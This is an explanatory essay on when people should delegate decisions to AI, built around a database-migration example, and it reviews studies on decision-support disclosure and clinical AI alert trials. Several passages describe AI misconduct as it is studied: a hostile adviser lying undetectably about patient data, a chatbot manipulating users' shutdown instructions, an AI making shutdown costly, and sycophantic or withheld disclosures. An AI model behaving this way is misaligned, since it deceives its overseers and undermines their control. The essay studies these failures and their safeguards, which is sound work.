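Differences in values make it much harder to justify handing every decision to an AI. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a human can rationally do so only if the AI shares every strict preference between actions that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible decisions is wide. Under those conditions, a gap in values will produce a disagreement about some pair of actions, and the choice between those two would also be left to the AI. Herrmann and colleagues therefore conclude that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

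Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In another of their examples, someone will offer the human a bet on rain at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will say either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that she would take 60% to mean certain rain and 40% to mean none. At any price, she does at least as well by letting the AI decide as by deciding without its forecast. They can still disagree about a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains. If the AI says 60%, it will turn the bet down, even though she would take that forecast to mean the bet was sure to win.

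In another example, whether Alice should let Bob decide depends on how far his values differ from hers. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it shut and get 0. Without Bob, she would open it and get 2 on average. Bob learns one value that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut only on learning that it doesn't contain the 8, and letting him decide would be worth 7/3 to her on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal probability. Letting him decide therefore gives her an average of 23/12, slightly under 2, so she should decide for herself. If his bias were only half a point either way, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned Bob, and she should let him decide.

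Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, the range of problems and options it can access. If Bob could open good boxes that Alice can't get to, she might gain from employing him even if he charged a fee. An AI that can rewrite the conversion script has a useful option that the manager lacks. But greater reach could also include harmful options, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating people.

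### An AI that may be hostile

Alice knew what Bob's biases might be, but the designer in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or to do harm. The designer is deciding which patients to treat, and gains 1 for treating someone who needs it and loses 1 for treating someone who doesn't. Existing data show that 40% of patients need treatment. The designer can give the AI a further attribute of the patients, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how that attribute relates to their need for treatment.

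In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer earns 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the existing data, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

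The AI in this model makes no decisions. The designer has the final say over every patient but still does worse than if they ignored the AI, because a hostile adviser controls the information they use to decide. Keeping the final say protects the designer only if the advice can be checked independently or can affect only a limited number of decisions.

The designer can set such a limit by giving the AI an attribute that singles out just under 20% of the patients. The AI can then influence how the designer treats that small group, but it cannot credibly argue for treating the rest, because even if the rest included every patient who needs treatment, those patients would make up less than half of it. The best case is now a gain of about 0.2 and the worst case is a loss of about 0.2.

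Let α be the probability that the AI is hostile, and suppose an aligned AI produces the best case and a hostile one produces the worst. Full access is then worth 0.4 − α, limited access is worth 0.2 − 0.4α, and no access is worth 0. The designer should give full access if α is below one third, limited access if it is between one third and one half, and none if it is higher. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of every known subgroup need treatment, the middle range disappears, and the designer should switch from full access to none when α reaches one half. These figures assume an extreme case, in which the hostile AI knows the truth and acts to produce the worst possible result. A mildly biased AI would do less damage but might be harder to notice.

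### What it takes for the human to be in control

If the final say isn't enough by itself, what else does the human need? In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt answer this for the simplest instruction, an order to shut down. They set the human's utility U so that 0 is a neutral outcome, and define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human orders a shutdown, the AI shuts down, along with any other AI systems it has created. This must hold even for orders she would never actually give.
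- *Vigilance*: the human orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue is worse than stopping it.
- *Caution*: stopping the AI is no worse than neutral on average.

An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI is beneficial, meaning that its average utility to the human is at least 0. When continuing looks worse than stopping, she orders a halt and the AI obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So overall she does at least as well as if she had always stopped the AI, and caution ensures that always stopping it would give her at least 0.

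Caution keeps the AI from making it worse for the manager to stop it than to let it continue, which could happen even if she is vigilant and the AI would obey her. For example, if the AI deletes the old database before it has filled the new one, stopping halfway would mean a loss of 50 for the manager. If she then learns that the risk of corruption is 40%, she will let the AI continue, because an expected loss of 6 is better than a certain loss of 50.

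An AI is *non-obstructive* if running it is no worse for the human than shutting it down, even if her values and behaviour were to change in certain ways. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves her vigilant. If an AI would ignore even one order, a person who cared enormously about that order would be better off without the AI.

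An AI can produce the right outcome without leaving anyone in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It stops talking to the people who want it to stop and continues with those who don't, so it is perfectly aligned if judged by its results. But for someone who just wants the chatbot to obey, this behavior is worth −1, while shutting the chatbot down is worth 0.

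The chatbot's method can also fail if the AI is wrong about how the person responds to manipulation. In a related example, a person wants one of three things, and manipulation shifts her report to the next one on the list. An AI that knows this can manipulate her, decode the report and do slightly better than by asking honestly. But if she reports accurately whatever the AI does, the decoding gives the wrong answer and her expected utility is −2/3. With either kind of person, an AI that doesn't manipulate her and follows her instruction achieves 2/3.

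### Why vigilance depends on disclosure

Vigilance is a condition on the human, but a shutdown-instructable AI has to make sure she meets it. The definition uses the correct expected values given her information and the AI's actual policy, even if she believes they are different. If the manager's own records support a 40% risk but she has misread it as 5%, she isn't vigilant when she lets the migration run, and the AI has to correct her. It also has to speak up if it normally reports only good news, because its silence would then be a bad sign that she might easily miss.

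When the AI has evidence that a manager lacks, her vigilance is less closely tied to good outcomes. If she halts every migration, she counts as vigilant even if nobody tells her anything, but she gets no migrations done. Carey and Everitt point out that better information about what the AI will do lets her be vigilant with fewer halts.

Suppose half of all migrations have a 50% risk of corruption and half have a 10% risk, and only the AI can tell which are which. The average risk is 30%, so a migration is worth −2 on average, and a vigilant manager who can't tell them apart stops them all and earns 0. If the AI tells her the risk each time, she stops the dangerous ones and approves the others, which are worth 6 each, so she earns an average of 3 per proposed migration.

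If the average risk is low, she could be vigilant and still approve a migration that the AI privately knows is a bad idea. The theorem guarantees only that she does no worse than neutral on average, and she could do much better with the AI's help.

A designer can't simply program these conditions into an AI, because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, which nobody can write down. If a designer could, they could tell the AI to maximize it and wouldn't need to keep a human in charge. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training an AI to explain the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate those plans, and rewarding actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

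Obedience is easier to aim for because it can be defined without referring to the human's values. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates, so the AI has nothing to gain by actually rejecting them. In tests on navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and changes while still performing well. Such an AI still needs a human who knows when to stop it.

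### A test for who should decide

A designer can start by estimating how often the AI is right when the two disagree. Write r for this, as before, and s and f for the chances that the manager postpones after a correct and after a mistaken warning. By the earlier comparison with silent override, she should keep the decision if

8(1 − r)(1 − f) > 6r(1 − s).

With s at 70% and f at 30%, this holds until r reaches about 76%. Even an AI that is right in three out of four disagreements should leave the decision to her, because she already acts on most of its correct warnings.

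The designer should then allow for the chance that the AI's objective is wrong. This chance makes the power to cancel a job much safer to delegate than the power to run one. Suppose that letting a sound AI decide would raise the manager's payoff by 2 per migration. If the AI may only cancel migrations, a hostile one can lower her payoff by at most 10 each time, so delegation is worthwhile if the chance of hostility is below one in six. If the AI may also start migrations against her wishes, it can lower her payoff by 30, and the chance must be below one in sixteen.

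Other facts are harder to put a number on, but they can still settle the matter.

| What to check | Leave the decision with the human if | Consider letting the AI decide if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's record | nobody has scored its past disagreements on this kind of question | it has a long record and wins well above the break-even share |
| The AI's values | an undetected bias could change its choices | any likely bias is too small to change them |
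| Where the knowledge is | the AI can show her its evidence, or she knows things it doesn't | she can pass on what she knows, but the AI cannot |
| The human's response | she heeds good warnings more often than bad ones | she reacts the same way to both |
| The range of decisions | the AI would face new and varied problems | the decisions are all of one familiar kind |
| The cost of a mistake | the damage is large or permanent | she can stop the AI safely and undo what it did |

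For tonight's migration, most of these favour letting the manager keep the final say. The AI can show her the date fields, she may know about a repair to the script, and corrupted records could be hard to restore. She might still authorize the AI in advance to pause any migration it considers too risky and wait for her reply. An unnecessary pause would cause her little trouble, and she could end it with a one-word reply.

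## Deciding what to disclose, and when to interrupt

When an AI pauses for a manager's approval, the manager needs enough information to decide. Many approval prompts don't supply it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and their users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the AI run whatever code the script contains.

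### What an adequate disclosure contains

The case for deferring to the human assumed that the AI tells them everything it has observed. A real AI has to be briefer, but it can still cover seven things.

| What to disclose | What the manager can do with it |
|---|---|
| The disputed fact | See that the disagreement is about the risk and not about how much the records matter |
| The AI's probability | Compare it with her own 5% |
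| The evidence and its source | Open the script and look for herself |
| Evidence on the other side | Judge the warning without guessing what it leaves out |
| What the AI has not checked | Fill the gap if she knows the answer |
| The consequence for the decision | Tell whether the disagreement matters tonight |
| What would change the AI's mind | Settle the question with a test |

A poor disclosure for the migration might read:

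> Warning: possible data integrity issues. Continue with migration?

This is true, but the manager can't distinguish it from routine caution. Nineteen of her team's twenty migrations went well, so she will probably say yes. A good disclosure would read:

> I think there's about a 40% chance that tonight's migration will corrupt customer records, compared with 5% based on your team's past migrations. I compared the two databases and found date fields that the conversion script may misread (the lines are attached). My estimate accounts for the three clean rehearsals. I couldn't find out whether anyone repaired the script this afternoon. The risk is close to zero if someone did and about 60% if nobody did. By your figures, the migration is worth running only if the risk is below 25%. A clean test on the doubtful dates would also change my mind. Should I run it tonight or wait?

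If the manager knows about the repair, she can answer at once.

The good version has the drawback of taking longer to read. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) rates agents' questions on how much work they make for the user. An easy question is short, has a clear purpose, asks one thing, avoids jargon and names a concrete action. The message above is meant to meet that standard by opening with the disagreement and ending with a single question.

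### Choosing which facts to show

The AI may have looked at hundreds of fields, and the manager will not read about them all, so the AI has to choose which to disclose. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* models this choice. An algorithm sees every feature of a case and reveals a few, and a human guesses the rest before deciding. A *sophisticated* human takes into account how the algorithm chose what to reveal, while a *naive* one treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them.

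Suppose a case consists of a small number, 0 or 1, and a large number, 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can reveal only one of the two numbers. It reveals the small number when their sum is odd and the large number otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees a small number of 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the large number must be 0. A naive reader who sees the same 1 guesses 4.5, halfway between 0 and 9. Over all four cases, the sophisticated reader makes no errors, while the naive reader has an average squared error of 10.25. If the algorithm always revealed the large number, the naive reader's average would be only 0.25.

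The same thing can happen with the migration. Say the AI ran ten rehearsals and shows the manager the worst one, in which 40 records failed. If she takes it for a typical rehearsal, she will overestimate the risk. The AI can mislead her this way without intending to. It can prevent the mistake by telling her that this was the worst of ten. She then also knows that no more than 40 records failed in any rehearsal, which is somewhat reassuring.

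Designers can't count on readers to work out a clever rule for choosing which features to reveal, and finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the algorithm may reveal only one feature. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* therefore recommends designing for naive readers. When the features are independent and each is either present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0), hiding one from a naive reader who gave it probability p adds (x − p)² to the squared error, so the best policy is to reveal the features that would surprise the reader most. Hiding a misread date field that the manager thought 5% likely adds about 0.9, while hiding a large table she thought 50% likely adds 0.25, so the AI should show her the date field.

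Showing a reader more facts can make her judgments less accurate. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes, simulated readers made smaller errors when shown ten well-chosen features than when shown all 43, because some true facts mislead a reader who interprets them with a simplified model. But the algorithm that chose the features had an exact model of how these readers would respond. An AI that is less sure how its reader will respond should keep the remaining facts where she can find them.

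### Verdict, evidence and stated confidence

The good disclosure gives the manager a probability and a break-even point but no recommendation to postpone. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested what a recommendation adds. They asked 290 people whether sets of sixteen words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence but saw no recommendation.

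All the groups were about equally accurate. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, and those with more expertise shifted just as much. People who saw only the evidence kept roughly the same standard as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. If this carries over to warnings, a plain "postpone" might make the manager quicker to postpone whether or not the AI is right. Even if the AI withholds its recommendation, it should still disclose the 40%, since that number is its contrary belief.

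Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, no format did significantly better than the bare answer. On logic problems from a law school admission test, the format mattered a great deal:

| What people saw | Accuracy | AI errors they corrected |
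|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Each group had only twenty people, but one plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check a verbal argument step by step. The manager can check a conversion script in much the same way. An explanation that nobody can check may only reassure people. In a smaller experiment on the visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

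Readers also have to use the evidence they are given. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with the AI's advice 50% of the time when they used the evidence and 64% of the time when they didn't. They chose when to use it, so they may have done so mainly when they already doubted the advice.

On the logic problems, adding probabilities to the answer didn't improve accuracy. Vaguer expressions of doubt may not help either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate.

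An AI's stated confidence becomes more useful once people learn how it relates to the AI's accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence, and told them the result each time. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten of fifty rounds. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the people in that group never learned the pattern.

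The manager won't get fifty quick rounds to learn from. Her team has done about twenty migrations, and if she postpones one, she may never find out whether it would have failed. The AI could make up for some of this missing experience by reporting its record, such as how many migrations failed when it had estimated the chance of failure at around 40%.

### Before or after she has made up her mind

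The manager had already ordered the migration when the AI warned her. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to advice after they have made a decision, using more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

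Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the human and the AI judge separately and a second human, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time.

In these datasets, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. At that rate, the earlier formula for the migration, 6rs − 8(1 − r)f, makes warning the manager worth about 0.65 more than obeying her in silence. Letting a colleague break the tie is worth about 1.0 more than silent obedience, before counting the colleague's time. The colleague's vote is better than a warning only if the AI is right in more than about 54% of disagreements, because the colleague is also more likely than the warned manager to side with the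 AI when it is wrong. The manager can keep the final say by treating the colleague's estimate as further evidence.

The AI can also be influenced by the human's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had doctors diagnose written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 85% when it went first and 82% when it went second. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant, but in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. Such agreement adds little as a second opinion, so the migration agent should record its 40% estimate before it sees the manager's 5%.

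### When a warning is worth the interruption

By the AI's beliefs, going ahead is worth −6 and postponing is worth 0. If a warning makes the manager reverse her order with probability q, it is worth 6q. The AI should give it when

6q > c,

where c is the cost of her attention. For any estimated risk p above 25%, the condition is q(40p − 10) > c. Suppose that c is 0.1. The AI should then warn her tonight if there is more than one chance in sixty that she will listen. If it had put the risk at 26%, going ahead would be worth −0.4, and q would have to exceed 25%.

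This is a simple case of an approach that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz developed for software assistants. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes it, the assistant weighs how important a message is against how disruptive it would be to interrupt, and also considers waiting. If the manager is in a meeting and the migration starts at midnight, the AI can reduce c by telling her after the meeting.

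The formula can undervalue a warning because it treats the manager's answer as unrelated to the actual risk. In the earlier case where only she knows whether the script was repaired, she reverses the order two thirds of the time, so the formula gives 4. But she reverses it exactly when the script is unsafe, so the warning is worth about 9.3 (the difference between 3.3 and −6). An AI should interrupt more readily when the human may know something it doesn't.

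The formula can also overvalue a warning because it assumes the AI's 40% is correct. At the 34% rate in Berger and colleagues' data, the AI would value its warning at about 2, but a designer who allowed for the AI's mistakes would value it at the 0.65 calculated above.

In practice, an AI may be bad at estimating any of these quantities. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models serve simulated customers, who revealed their preferences only when asked. One method, which asked a question only if its estimated value exceeded a set threshold, took up slightly more of the customers' attention than having no limit (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale). A flat limit of one to three questions reduced the figure to 13.7, and the models still earned about 90% of the reward they earned without a limit.

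A flat limit on warnings is risky because the AI might reach it before finding the date fields. Zhang and colleagues exempted mandatory confirmations from their limit, and a designer could exempt serious warnings too. Their test of a question's value is also useful here. It requires the answer to be necessary, missing from the conversation, impossible to look up and available from the user. Before interrupting the manager, the migration agent should try the script on a few doubtful dates. If the script handles them all correctly, the agent may have nothing to report.

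### How minor alerts weaken serious ones

The value of q depends on what else the AI has been sending, though we have treated it as fixed so far. The values of q in the table below are invented. Each minor alert concerns a migration that the AI puts at a 26% risk, so the alert is worth 0.4 if the manager heeds it. Every alert takes up attention worth 0.1.

| Minor alerts per serious warning | q (invented) | Serious warning, 6q − 0.1 | All minor alerts, each 0.4q − 0.1 | Total |
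|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.9 | +0.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.0 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The first five minor alerts reduce the value of the serious warning by 1.2, or 0.24 each, which is more than the net value of 0.18 that a minor alert appears to have at a q of 70%. The designer should add this 0.24 to the 0.1 deducted for the attention each alert takes. With q at 50%, a minor alert must then be worth about 0.7 when the manager heeds it, instead of 0.2.

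Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a decline. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But regular users also approve 97% of permission prompts, while they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Part of that gap must exist because most commands are harmless, though plans may also be easier to judge than commands.

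Anthropic's solution was to have an automatic classifier review each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include tonight's migration.

An approval given out of habit is poor evidence of what someone wants. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. An AI that learned from such clicks might conclude that the person clicking doesn't mind risk.

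Hospitals have had this problem for years. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, clinicians typically override 87% of alerts about drug interactions. One medical centre produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, and a redesign cut the volume by 75%. But clinicians who override an alert may still be paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that they may be responding to a duplicate message or a known exception. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert, possibly because many alerts concerned drugs that the patient had already taken without trouble. The study suggests letting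 clinicians "snooze" such an alert for a year.

The migration agent could similarly put minor doubts in a weekly summary, and repeat a warning that the manager has already answered only if the facts have changed.

An AI can also hold back when it has little to offer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people an AI adviser for a series of financial decisions. For some participants, the AI explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two decisions. Among people who considered themselves experts, this raised acceptance of its later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The advice was equally good either way, and the AI chose at random when to abstain, so the difference came from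 how people reacted to a selective adviser. The self-described experts seem to have found the selective adviser less tiring to deal with.

The manager has done twenty migrations, so she may well respond like the experts. But she needs to know what the AI's silence means. If it found the date fields but couldn't estimate the risk, it should tell her that, because otherwise she would think it had found no problem.

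### When the AI agrees instead of disclosing

An AI can't disclose a contrary belief it has already given up. Language models often abandon a correct answer because the user seems to disagree, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which just asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers.

Newer models vary widely in how often they adopt a user's suggested answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told models that the user favoured a different answer, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 adopted fewer wrong suggestions than Sonnet 5, but also fewer correct ones.

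Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that the models were giving an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, rather than just flattering the user. If the manager mentions that she puts the risk at 5%, the AI might lower its own estimate below 25%. It would then find no conflict and run the migration without a warning.

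An AI can also fail by leaving out relevant information. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shopping agent that noted a restriction on cancelling an order in its private reasoning but didn't mention it to the customer, who confirmed the cancellation. When another version of the agent mentioned the restriction, the customer decided not to cancel.

To detect these failures, an evaluator can give the AI the same migration files several times and change only what the manager says.

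| What the manager says | Sound response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the risk | Reports about 40% and the date fields | Notes the fields privately but doesn't mention them |
| She thinks it is 5%, with no reason given | Stays near 40% | Falls below 25% |
| A colleague repaired the script, and the log confirms it | Falls well below 25% | Stays near 40% |
| A colleague repaired the script, but the log shows no change | Points out the discrepancy | Accepts the repair as fact |

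The evaluator should run each version several times, since a model that is unsure may change its answer without any pressure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that some apparent sycophancy is uncertainty of this kind. The evaluator should also vary the wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that models can respond quite differently to a claim when the user phrases it as a question.

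It also helps to record how the answer changed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts a move from the correct answer to the user's wrong one separately from a move to "uncertain". A migration agent that moves from 40% to "hard to say" hasn't agreed with the manager, but she will probably go ahead anyway. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes *regressive* sycophancy, in which pressure turns a right answer into a wrong one, from *progressive* sycophancy, in which pressure turns a wrong answer into a right one. An AI that never changed its answer would show neither, so keeping its estimate when the manager merely asserts 5% should count as a good result only if the AI also revises that estimate in response to the repair log.

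## Checking whether people decide better once they are told

Nobody has published how often people heed correct warnings (s) and mistaken warnings (f) about database migrations. The best measurements of anything similar come from medicine, where researchers have given working clinicians an AI that objects to their plans, left the decision to the clinicians, and tracked the patients' outcomes.

### How AI Consult raises an objection

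Penda Health runs sixteen primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the AI that Penda built into its record system, which is called AI Consult. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

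- Green means no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

An officer can acknowledge a red alert and then carry on as before. This is close to inform-then-defer, except that the AI gives no probability and works only from what the officer has typed. It has no way to detect, for example, that the child described in the notes is now running around the waiting room.

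Penda's staff took some time to work out when the AI should interrupt. They considered checking the plan only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that officers couldn't realistically fill, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

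### Better notes, similar patients

Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, which is about one fewer treatment error for every fourteen visits. The officers also seemed to learn from the alerts, because the share of visits in which the AI's first output was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

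The patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published figures, the reviewers appear to have found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. If so, most of these errors had no effect that the patient had noticed by the time of the call.

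In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 52 of 103 clinical officers to receive AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the AI phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or was harmed by something like a missed diagnosis.

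Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the other group (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the adjusted result is consistent with no difference between the groups.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. The trial randomised officers, and those with AI happened to see far more of the patients at some clinics than at others. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the AI, an uneven split like this can hide a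 benefit. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both together | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

In this example, the AI prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but it looks slightly harmful when the clinics' figures are combined. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic were estimated separately.

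The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit because its interval includes zero effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The AI had a much clearer effect on the notes. When an expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high.

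### What officers did with a thousand red alerts

The panel of six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them (about 92%), neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

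It would be easy to read that last figure as the share of rejections that were mistaken. But the panel judged every decision about the advice, including decisions to follow it. A diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues gives the breakdown:

| What the officer did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
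| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

When officers rejected the advice completely, the panel thought they were right only 8% of the time. But in most of the unjustified decisions, officers followed only part of the advice, and these cases are harder to interpret. An officer who stopped a dangerous drug but skipped a recommended blood test might be counted the same way as one who fixed a spelling mistake and kept the drug.

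The same diagram allows a rough estimate of s and f, because it also shows how officers responded to good and bad advice.

| | Safe and appropriate advice (918) | Unsafe or inappropriate advice (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 20% | 21% |
| Followed at least partly | 78% | 60% |

Officers were no more likely to fully follow good advice than bad advice. If partial compliance also counts as heeding the warning, they heeded 78% of good advice (s) and 60% of bad advice (f), so they distinguished between the two to some extent. The 60% figure is based on only 42 alerts.

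Suppose the manager responded to warnings at these rates and her AI was right 96% of the time, which is how often the panel thought AI Consult was right, leaving out neutral cases. With the migration's payoffs, she would do about 1.1 worse per disagreement by keeping the final say than by letting the AI cancel migrations on its own, so the earlier test would favour taking the decision away from her.

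But "safe and appropriate" doesn't mean the advice was better than the officer's own plan. The panel also worked from written records, as the AI had. An officer might have ignored a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, and if nobody wrote that down, the panel would see only an officer ignoring good advice. At the same values of s and f, the manager should keep the final say if the AI is right in fewer than about 71% of disagreements, so the accuracy of the panel's grading matters a great deal.

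### Grading by doctors who had seen the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of grading. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently. Later, the physician graded the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

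After seeing the AI's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Academic doctors who reviewed the notes of 59 patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by about 16 percentage points after the workers revised them. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of under 4 points, which could be chance. Across all the patients in the blinded comparison, these physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice reduced this by less than one point.

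The academic doctors may have been right about some of these patients. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the benefits of treatment appear years later. Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. They showed that the advice led workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections. It didn't lead them to catch significantly more real cases of any of the three.

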